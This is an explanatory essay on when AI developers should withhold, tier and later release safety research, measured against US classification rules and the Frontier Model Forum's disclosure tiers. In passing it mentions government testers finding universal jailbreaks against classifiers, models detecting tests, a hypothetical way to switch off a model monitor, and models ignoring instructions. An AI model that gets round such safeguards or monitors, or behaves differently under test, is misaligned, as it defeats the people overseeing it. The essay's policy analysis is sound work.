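# How AI developers should classify and later declassify safety-relevant research

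## What AI developers keep back, and how governments classify secrets

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse and study how models go wrong. This work produces safety-relevant research, meaning findings, tests and technical details that bear on how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. Someone has to decide whether to publish each piece of research, share it with a few outsiders or keep it inside the company. Classifying information means restricting it to a defined group, and declassifying it means lifting that restriction.

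Governments have made such decisions about military and diplomatic secrets for much longer. In testimony to a US Senate committee for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Goitein (2023) dates the modern American system to a 1940 order by President Franklin Roosevelt. That system has written rules and eight decades of documented mistakes, so it is a useful standard for judging what companies do.

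### What developers withhold

Some of the withheld material is safety findings. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public therefore knows that the flaws exist, that they pose no immediate threat and that they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods, so the public does not know how the researchers found the flaws.

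Developers may also hold back the questions and methods they use in evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. For example, questions that check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon could point a reader towards the hard steps. Once the questions circulate online, they may also end up in a later model's training data, and a high score would then reflect memory more than ability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, and that the field lacks evaluation techniques that hold up against such models. Publishing a test's design probably makes it easier for models to recognise the test.

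The case for secrecy is clearest for details of safeguards and security, because attackers could use them to get past the protections. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report that the testers found ways around the classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

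It is harder to decide whether to disclose training and compute data. One example is the share of a company's computing power that goes to models working on its own research. Outsiders could use that figure to judge how fast AI is taking over AI research, but a competitor could use it to infer the company's research strategy. Charnock and colleagues add that a visible shift of computing power towards internal use might push rivals to speed up their own automated research, which would leave everybody worse off.

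Finally, developers write risk reports, in which they argue, with evidence, how much danger their models pose. For its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, existing internal documents and answered its questions. A company can publish the conclusions of such a report and keep the supporting evidence for readers like METR. The law leaves much of this choice open. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on advanced AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports on how developers use their models. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose or make public.

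*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) names two concerns that weigh against full openness, which are information hazards (the risk of harm from true information becoming known) and commercial confidentiality. Weapons questions and filter designs are mostly information hazards, while computing figures are mostly a matter of commercial confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues also list as a drawback the public or regulatory scrutiny that may follow news that models work with little human oversight. This fits neither category and seems to harm only the company.

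### The American rules

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules that federal agencies follow today. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, supervises the system. National Security Council staff began to overhaul the rules in June 2022, but the talks had produced no new policy by the end of 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In August 2026, ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) still named the order as the source of the rules, and no successor seems to have appeared by December.

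An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has written authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure.
- The official can reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

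The order sets three levels of classification according to the damage a leak could reasonably be expected to cause to national security: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious" damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. It defines damage but not "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so officials must use their judgement to choose between levels. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt about the level should choose the lower.

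The first decision that a piece of information needs protection is called original classification. The power to make it belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials whom the President designates, and people to whom they delegate it in writing. In the 2024 fiscal year, agencies reported 1,661 such delegations to ISOO, 694 of which allowed classification up to Top Secret. At one agency, ISOO found four people who held this power but had not used it in nearly 15 years.

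Far more people handle secrets than create them. Goitein puts the number of people with security clearances above four million. To read classified information, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need that particular information for their job. When one of them writes something new that repeats or summarizes a secret, the new text must carry the old marking. This is called derivative classification, and it requires no authority to classify because, in principle, the writer makes no new decision about what is secret. In the 2017 fiscal year, the last with public figures, Goitein counts more than 50,000 original classification decisions and nearly 50 million derivative ones.

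Those writers learn what is already secret from a classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that need protection and gives a level, a reason and a duration for each. A responsible official must approve each guide in writing. Agencies have more than two thousand guides, which the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes as the "detailed operating instructions" of the system.

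When classifying information, the official must also set a date or event for its declassification. If the official can't identify either, the default is ten years, or up to 25 if the information's sensitivity requires it. Information that would reveal a human intelligence source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer, but no information may stay classified indefinitely.

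Declassification can come about in several ways.

| Route | What sets it off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Date or event | The date arrives or the event happens | The classifying official, in advance |
| Early declassification | The information no longer meets the standard | That official, a successor, a supervisor or an official with delegated power |
| Automatic declassification | A record of permanent historical value turns 25 | Nobody, unless the agency obtains an exemption |
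| Systematic review | An exempted historical record comes up for another look | The originating agency or the head of the National Archives |
| Mandatory review | Someone requests a specific document | The originating agency, then an appeals panel |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists further procedures in which Congress or the President makes the final decision. A request under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records, can also prompt a review.

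### One document from creation to release

Suppose that in May 2012 a Defense Department engineer discovers that an intruder on the right network could switch off the backup generators at several military bases. The engineer writes a four-page memo but has no authority to classify it. The engineer therefore protects the memo as though it were secret and sends it to the office responsible, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

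An official there checks the memo against the conditions. The government produced it, and the list of categories includes vulnerabilities of installations. The official judges that an attacker could do serious damage by leaving a base without power, so the level is Secret. A contractor is expected to replace the faulty software by the end of 2018, so the official sets the declassification date at 31 December 2018. The official marks the memo with its level, their own name and position, the office, the date and a short reason. They also mark each portion separately, with the pages on how the generators work unclassified and the paragraphs on the flaw Secret. The official adds an entry to the department's classification guide.

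A year later a budget analyst paraphrases the flaw in a request for replacement money. The analyst looks up the guide, marks the paragraph Secret and copies the 2018 date. If the analyst had also used a second secret document with a 2030 date, the information based on both would have taken the later date.

The memo's classification formally expires on the last day of 2018, but Goitein explains that in practice information stays classified until an agency reviews it, and that a review is highly unlikely before the 25-year mark unless someone requests one. So the memo is still classified in 2021, when a historian asks for it under mandatory review. The reviewers see that the faulty software is gone and declassify the text, though they may still remove a passage that some other law protects. If they had refused, the historian could have appealed within the department and then to the panel. If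 nobody had asked, and the memo had counted as a record of permanent historical value, the 25-year rule would have applied to it on 31 December 2037.

The historian gets the memo nine years after the engineer wrote it and more than two years after the flaw disappeared. That is a mediocre result, but at each stage a rule required a specific person to act, and an outsider could intervene.

### Where the comparison weakens

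A similar memo at an AI developer might describe a way to switch off the system that monitors its models. The executive order would not normally apply, because the government neither owns nor controls the information. The company would rely on contracts with its staff and on trade-secret law.

The order can, however, cover work that a company does for the government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also points to two statutes that reach further. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of patent applications that bear on national security. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying sensitive AI research, including research outside government. Currently, no general secrecy statute supports a developer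 that keeps its research secret.

An employee who leaks a company's findings will usually have less to fear than an official who leaks state secrets, so corporate secrecy is probably easier to break and in that respect less harmful. But the order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and a company that writes its own confidentiality policy can leave such limits out.

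A developer also has no freedom-of-information duty, which makes abuse easier, with little to offset it. Federal agencies told ISOO that they had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working on declassification in the 2024 fiscal year, 539 of them handling freedom-of-information requests. The historian in the example could start such a request at an agency by sending a letter, but a developer can ignore the letter. Regulators may receive some of the material under laws such as SB 53, but a regulator's right to a summary is much narrower than a citizen's right to ask for a document.

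The lack of an outside appeals body has a similar effect. Government staff who believe that information is wrongly classified are supposed to challenge it, with protection against retaliation, and they can take the dispute to the same appeals panel as the historian. The panel is outside the agency in question but inside the government, with members from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, and the intelligence and security leadership. Its rulings bind the agency unless the President overturns them. In a company, the management that chose secrecy or the board above it makes the final decision.

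Competition gives a developer a reason to withhold almost anything, including facts with no bearing on safety. The developer can present a commercial secret as a dangerous one, and outsiders who cannot see the material have little way to tell the difference. Competition also makes secrets harder to keep for long, because rivals may make similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses, and they acknowledged in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Competition can also encourage disclosure. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer may improve its practices, and want to be seen doing so, once a competitor has publicly shown better ones.

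Companies' information goes out of date faster than governments' does, and this is the difference most in the companies' favour. The government keeps information classified for ten years by default, whereas Charnock and colleagues propose releasing facts about a model's family after "a short delay" and reporting its test scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Keeping a retired model's filter design secret protects very little, unless the model's successor uses the same design. Secrecy that ends after a few months should do less lasting harm than secrecy that runs for decades, but this depends on someone lifting it on time.

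The cryptographic weaknesses age more slowly, because they lie in the underlying mathematics and will stay dangerous for as long as people use the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. When information ages quickly, outsiders also have less time to use it. A risk report published after the model's retirement may still interest historians, but it comes too late to help a regulator decide whether the model is safe to run.

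## Good and bad reasons for withholding safety research

Developers have six main grounds for keeping safety research secret, and some are much better than others.

| Ground | Harm the developer wants to prevent | When the ground is good |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker learns how to make a weapon or break into a system | The attacker lacks the information and could act on it |
| Safeguard evasion | An attacker gets past the filters or monitoring around a model | That safeguard, or a close relative of it, is still running |
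| Test contamination | A test's questions reach training data, so later scores mean little | Somebody still relies on the test |
| Acceleration | Rivals build stronger models before anyone can make them safe | The information would speed up rivals' capabilities more than their safety work |
| Trade secrets | A competitor gets for free what the developer paid to learn | The information has commercial value, and outsiders don't need it to judge a danger |
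| Embarrassment or liability | Bad publicity, lawsuits or new regulation | Almost never |

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm, and its categories include most of these. The term "information hazard" covers a terrorist obtaining a pathogen's genetic sequence, but also a rival copying a firm's product or news damaging a firm's reputation. Bostrom deliberately leaves open how these harms compare with the benefits of openness. A developer that calls a finding an information hazard has therefore shown only that releasing it might harm someone, possibly the developer itself.

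Test contamination is an unusual reason for withholding research because the harm requires no attacker. If the questions leak, the score becomes less reliable for everyone who uses it, including the developer. But this justifies withholding only the questions and answers. A developer can still publish what the test measures, how the model scored and a few sample questions, and it can release the rest when it retires the test.

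The one respectable argument for withholding research because it is embarrassing is that an AI developer's staff might stop writing down their worries if they expected every memo to reach a newspaper or a court. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates, whose members seemed to voice less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. That concern is a reason to protect drafts and internal arguments for a while, but it doesn't justify hiding what the staff eventually found.

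### Testing the argument for secrecy

The safety argument for withholding a finding needs four premises:

1. The information would help someone do harm.
2. That person would not soon get it some other way.
3. The developer can keep it secret.
4. The harm from publishing would exceed what defenders lose by not knowing.

Even a little information can help someone do harm. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as a blueprint for a bomb, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can persuade others to attempt it. He also describes attention hazards, where a writer points out the most dangerous item in a mass of public material and saves an attacker the search.

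Almost any safety finding could help somebody do harm, but *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A new insight mainly helps strong research teams, finished code helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train their own. A developer that thinks a paper is dangerous should therefore check whether it could publish the results without the code.

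Information about defences can help attackers too. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to screen Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, and the same reasoning applies to the filters around today's models.

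It is harder to judge whether attackers would get the information anyway. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe give two reasons to doubt that this is a decisive objection to OpenAI's policy. Many wrongdoers have less talent and computing power than the most capable ones, so secrecy may stop them even if it doesn't stop a state. Also, many people who could rebuild a model from a research paper could not have come up with the idea themselves.

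Researchers also argue that if they don't publish, another team soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make, because if all researchers expect others to publish, they will publish everything.

The rule works only if most of the field follows it. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes two American attempts at voluntary press censorship. The First World War scheme largely failed because publications outside it printed the censored information. In the Second World War, the government issued a narrow code that named specific types of military information, and publications generally complied. AI developers who want rivals to withhold the same things would probably do best with a short, specific list.

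Even strong legal protection may not keep a secret. In the 1970s a court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the court's order ended after a newspaper published similar information. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Still, keeping research secret for six months may be worthwhile if someone uses that time to fix the problem it describes.

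That leaves the loss to defenders, which depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, so researchers usually warn the company first and publish later. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. There is hardly any remedy for nuclear weapons, and knowing how a uranium centrifuge is designed doesn't help people protect themselves from a bomb.

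Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the software, because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

This conclusion fits some safety findings better than others. If a flaw affects one model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can fix it for every user at once and then publish. Early publication is much riskier when the flaw affects models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. A finding that fails Shevlane and Dafoe's test can still deserve publication, because their framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and holding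 companies to account.

### Grounds that the American order forbids

Obama's order bars officials from using secrecy to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The ban applies to classifying information, keeping it classified and failing to declassify it. Officials also may not delay the release of information that needs no protection, or classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security".

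These rules concern the official's purpose. An embarrassing fact can legitimately stay secret if releasing it would also damage national security, so an official with a bad motive can often cite a valid reason. The requirement to identify or describe the damage is a better safeguard, because a reviewer can check a description more easily than a motive.

Most of the list would suit an AI developer. It would stop a company from hiding a skipped test, a badly configured experiment or a broken promise. The ban on restraining competition wouldn't fully apply, since companies are supposed to compete and the law protects their trade secrets. But a developer that withholds research for commercial reasons could at least record that, so that nobody mistakes the secrecy for a safety measure.

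The exception for basic research is harder to apply. When a group of academics and officials debated secrecy in cryptography in the early 1980s, the computer scientist George Davida objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. AI research has the same difficulty, since a study of why models deceive their users may be basic science and also show how to make them do it.

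The American rules on nuclear secrets contain another ban that AI developers could borrow. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* bars officials from using nuclear classification to delay the release of information that bears "solely" on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" excludes information such as a description of a weak safeguard, which interests attackers as well as the public. A similar rule for AI developers might prevent them from withholding the number of serious incidents or the fact that a model failed a test, but still let them withhold the method.

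### When a detail "could accelerate other AI developers"

Suppose a company is studying why its models ignore instructions and finds a training method that fixes the problem. The method also makes the models much better at long tasks. The company withholds the method, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers", which is both a safety reason and a commercial one.

The safety argument for withholding a method is serious. If rivals adopt the method, everyone has stronger models sooner, and evaluators and lawmakers have less time to prepare. Competitors just behind the leader stand to gain the most, because they have the staff and computers to use the method immediately but haven't found it. Bostrom makes a related point about military research. If a leader's advances always leak after a while, faster research may give the leader no lasting advantage and only bring both sides to more destructive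 weapons sooner. The company also profits from secrecy, but that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

However, nearly everything a developer knows about its models could help a rival, so this reason could justify withholding almost anything. It also supports what the company would want to do anyway, and outsiders never see the company give anything up for it. Bostrom's argument fits poorly here too, because it is an argument for the leader to slow down. A company that withholds the method but uses it to train its next model is still accelerating AI, only with fewer participants, while its rivals' models continue to ignore instructions.

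The risk of accelerating AI development is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold methods than results. A rival learns little about building a better model from the fact that a developer's model ignored instructions in two of 50 trials, but the public learns something important. A company's safety reason for withholding a method is more credible if it shows the method to a regulator or a non-competing evaluator, offers rivals whatever part would make their models safer, and limits its own use of the method. A developer that cuts passages from an outside assessment, as Anthropic did with METR's, should say which cuts are for safety and which are for business.

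### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had a much stronger misuse argument for withholding their cryptographic findings. In their statement of 5 December, they withheld the methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

That July, Anthropic had instead published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help. It also warned cryptographers about HAWK before people came to depend on it.

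The December findings could clearly help someone do harm, but others might soon find them anyway. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the two companies really worked separately, a third capable group could probably succeed as well. But AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI "largely reproduced" in November what Anthropic had found in October. If OpenAI's researchers already knew there was something to find, their success is weaker evidence that outsiders would find it unprompted.

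If the same report is right, part of the secret was public within two days, because the report names the affected type as elliptic curve cryptography, a common way to protect data and the basis of Bitcoin's signatures. The methods seem to have stayed secret, but the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China might steal it, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that, according to Reuters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did so.

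It seems right to withhold the methods for attacking current encryption. Defenders lose little by not knowing them, because the post-quantum standards already provide a remedy that engineers can install without understanding the attack. But the remedy spreads slowly, so publishing the methods now would give attackers months or years to use them.

Whether to withhold the names of the algorithms is harder to decide. Attackers could use the names to choose where to look, which is Bostrom's attention hazard, but banks and hospitals could use them to decide which systems to replace first. Official warnings were a poor substitute. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) recounts that three federal bodies announced on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the National Security Agency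 (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, described the discoveries as "a significant threat". Now that a major newspaper has reported the type of cryptography, continuing to withhold the names probably hinders defenders more than attackers.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Writing two days before the joint statement, she described how rumours about AI and encryption had caused needless panic. But rumours can also spread because nobody who knows the details will share them, so her example supports a short delay better than a long one.

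Outsiders also have no way to check the companies' account. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about the July attacks, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because the researchers can share their code and anyone can confirm that it recovers secret keys. A modest speed-up is harder to confirm, and even a computer-checked proof needs experts to check that it proves the right statement. A company with a complete attack could probably convince sceptics by forging signatures on messages that the sceptics choose, without revealing the method. The joint statement offers no such demonstration, and it gives no date or event after which the companies will publish.

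### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

The American government faced a similar problem when academics began to publish serious work on codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how badly it started. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the organisers of a conference that its cryptography papers might break arms-export law. Soon afterwards the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep his encryption device secret, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no justification or end date, and withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

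The NSA had real reasons for concern, since published research could lead foreign governments to replace codes that the agency was able to break, or could expose weaknesses in American ones. Replacing equipment took decades. In 1982, some machines from shortly after the Second World War were still in service, and the agency was designing codes to last through 2030. But businesses needed strong encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage, so Wallerstein warned that too much secrecy could itself harm national security.

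A study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary trial, which began around 1981. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors remained free to ignore the result. Only Davida dissented, partly because he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

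By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the arrangement was still running, that the agency had asked for few changes, and that there seemed to have been no lasting chilling effect on academic research. Pierce, however, judged in 1984 that the scheme had failed, and quoted an earlier book's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

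Wallerstein's numbers suggest that verdict is too harsh. The whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. But the numbers can't show whether the review caught the dangerous results, because an author who had one could choose not to submit it. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would escape review this way.

In 2026 the companies that made the blockbuster discovery did take it to the government themselves. This supports voluntary cooperation, at least among a few companies with much to lose. The low rate of objections in the 1980s also suggests that an expert reviewer with a narrow task can leave most research alone. Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, few troublesome papers and a government agency that understood the work. AI safety research has far more authors,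 and the developers often understand their models better than any official does.

The default has also reversed, from publishing to withholding. An academic in 1981 intended to publish, and the NSA had to explain why a passage should be removed. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the information from the start, and an outsider who thinks they should name the algorithms has no equivalent of the five-member committee to ask.

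## Sorting material into tiers of disclosure

A developer can publish a study's result, show the method to a few outsiders and keep the most dangerous details to itself. In a tier system, the developer makes these choices by category. Each tier has a defined audience, and staff have a list of the kinds of information that belong in it.

The American government classifies information by how much damage a leak could do and uses separate rules to decide who may read it. Each of a developer's tiers directly specifies who may read the material in it.

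### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers only tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. It uses an asterisk to mark information whose tier may change with the test result.

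| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, general methods, methods and results of public benchmarks, profile of human participants, limitations, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\* |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, go-betweens | In-depth methods, full threat models\*, detailed analysis\*, model enhancements\* |
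| 3. Private | The developer and others who must act on the information | Training data, private datasets, specific vulnerabilities\* |

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can find mistakes in virology experiments. The public would see the subject, the type of test, the model's score, how human experts did, and one sample question with the virus's name removed. Trusted outsiders would also see the threat model and the model enhancements. The threat model describes who might misuse the model, how, and what help they would need from it. The enhancements are the extra training or tools the testers used to get the best performance out of the model. If the testers found a prompt that made the model give dangerous instructions, only people who could do something about the flaw would see the prompt, at least until the developer fixed the flaw or a set period ran out.

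Under the Forum's default, information goes to a wider audience only if there is high confidence that this won't create an information hazard or draw attention to a danger. Obama's order has the opposite default, since an official with significant doubt about the need to classify information should leave it unclassified. The Forum's default is easier to defend in biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic and nobody can take back a published method. But it is hard to be highly confident that a fact will never help an attacker, so a nervous employee could use this default to withhold almost anything. The main protection against that is the Forum's list, which makes 11 of its 18 kinds of information public in the ordinary case.

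At first, developers did not follow even the public part of the list. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were published between April and June 2025 and were chosen because they were among the most detailed. None gave a sample question from any of its chemical or biological benchmarks, although the Frontier Model Forum had recommended including one in March and all three companies were members. The Forum's tiers are only recommendations, and its *Publications* page, which has entries up to July 2026, lists no revised version.

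The middle tier depends heavily on who counts as trusted, and the network the Frontier Model Forum has built is narrower than the audience in its list. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025 and have so far tried out only among themselves. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use what they learn only for nine safety and security purposes. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, and the Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies next.

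A small network probably makes its members more candid, because companies share less when they fear penalties or a loss of competitive advantage. The drawback is that only a company's competitors see its sensitive findings under this agreement. They can judge the technical work well, but they face the same critics and may not want to start a public argument about anyone's safety.

### When the tier depends on the result

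Eight of the 18 entries carry an asterisk, which marks a rule with exceptions. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but not if the test exposed a flaw in one of them that could significantly increase biological risk. Some entries without an asterisk also have exceptions, which are listed in the footnotes. A developer that would usually specify "virology" may write only "biology" if the results make the narrower term too revealing.

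The Forum also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that the details of the test are less hazardous if the ability isn't there, and that outsiders need those details to check the claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

This seems broadly right, and the developer's incentives add to the case. If a company finds that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it can release the model with fewer safeguards, so readers have good reason to check the finding. Announcing that the model is dangerous usually hurts the company, though it may also advertise how capable the model is. The argument is weakest in assuming that the test was accurate. If the testers missed an ability, the company has published details about a dangerous model.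 Also, a technique that fails to get dangerous help from this year's model may work on next year's.

Experts disagreed about model enhancements for a similar reason. Many wanted developers to publish these techniques, but the Forum found too little consensus to put them in the public tier. A low score is hard to interpret without knowing which techniques the testers used, because they may not have tried hard enough and a determined attacker might do better. But publishing the techniques could also show that attacker how to make a model better at dangerous tasks. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the amount of effort, such as the hours spent, or general principles, such as giving the model tools. Hours are a weak substitute, since testers may learn more about a model in 20 hours with a good technique than in 200 with a poor one.

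A rival standard favours publishing more. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They want the public report to describe the enhancement techniques in enough detail for readers to judge the test, and to include a basic threat model that states the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI abilities that matter. Their example of an attacker is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. This level of detail explains the test's purpose without describing an attack, so the Forum could probably accept it while still reserving "fully specified" threat models for trusted networks.

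### What silence gives away

If developers withhold details mainly when the news is bad, readers can guess that missing details mean bad news. Suppose 20% of new models cross a danger threshold. Developers withhold details for 90% of those models and for 10% of the others, perhaps to protect trade secrets in the latter case.

| Out of 100 models | Details withheld | Details published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
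| Crossed the threshold | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Did not cross it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

If a reader finds no details, the model is one of 26, of which 18 crossed the threshold. The chance that it is dangerous rises from 20% to 18/26, or about 69%. If the developer publishes the details, the chance falls to 2/74, or about 3%.

The strength of the inference depends on the ratio between the two withholding rates. A reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model crossed the threshold. Developers withhold details nine times as often for models that crossed it, so seeing that details were withheld raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, as before. If both rates were halved, developers would withhold details less often, but each instance would still multiply the odds by nine.

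The eight harmless models also fall under suspicion, which gives their developers a reason to publish. If the developers of six publish, 18 dangerous models and two harmless ones remain undisclosed, and the chance that an undisclosed model is dangerous rises to 90%.

This does little damage when the developer announces the overall risk level anyway, as the Forum recommends, because readers already know what they could have inferred from the silence. The problem is serious when the developer wants to hide the finding itself. The Forum thinks even a general finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a new biological threat. If a company has written "virology" in five reports and writes "biology" in the sixth, an attentive attacker may guess where to look.

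Developers can avoid this by fixing the tier before anyone knows the result. They would then withhold a given kind of information equally often for dangerous and harmless models, so withholding it would leave the reader's estimate at 20%. McCaslin and colleagues similarly propose that a report state which scores would count as evidence of danger or safety, and whether the developer chose those ranges before running the test. A developer could also give its list of tiers to an outside evaluator beforehand.

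This has a downside whichever tier the developer picks. In the example, always publishing would release details about 18 dangerous models that developers would otherwise have protected, while always withholding would keep the details of 72 harmless ones from the public. There are four harmless models for each dangerous one, so always withholding is the better rule only if publishing does more than four times as much harm in a dangerous case as it does good in a harmless one. That might be true of the name of a virus, but it almost certainly isn't true of the number of questions in a benchmark.

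Developers will also want an exception for unexpected discoveries. But if a company uses the exception only for alarming results, using it reveals that there is one. It would be safer for every report to include a section that only an outside evaluator sees, even when there is nothing remarkable to put in it. An unexpected discovery could then go there without changing what the public sees.

### Other ways to draw the lines

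The Forum mostly sorts whole categories of information, while Charnock and colleagues divide each answer by level of detail. They list questions about the models that a company uses for its own research, covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The public gets a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators get the specifics. Complete silence should be rarer because the public gets some answer to nearly every question. However, a developer can still make a summary vaguer when the news is bad.

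They recommend starting with four disclosures that should be useful without costing developers much:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the system that trains its most advanced models a human expert reviews, and how

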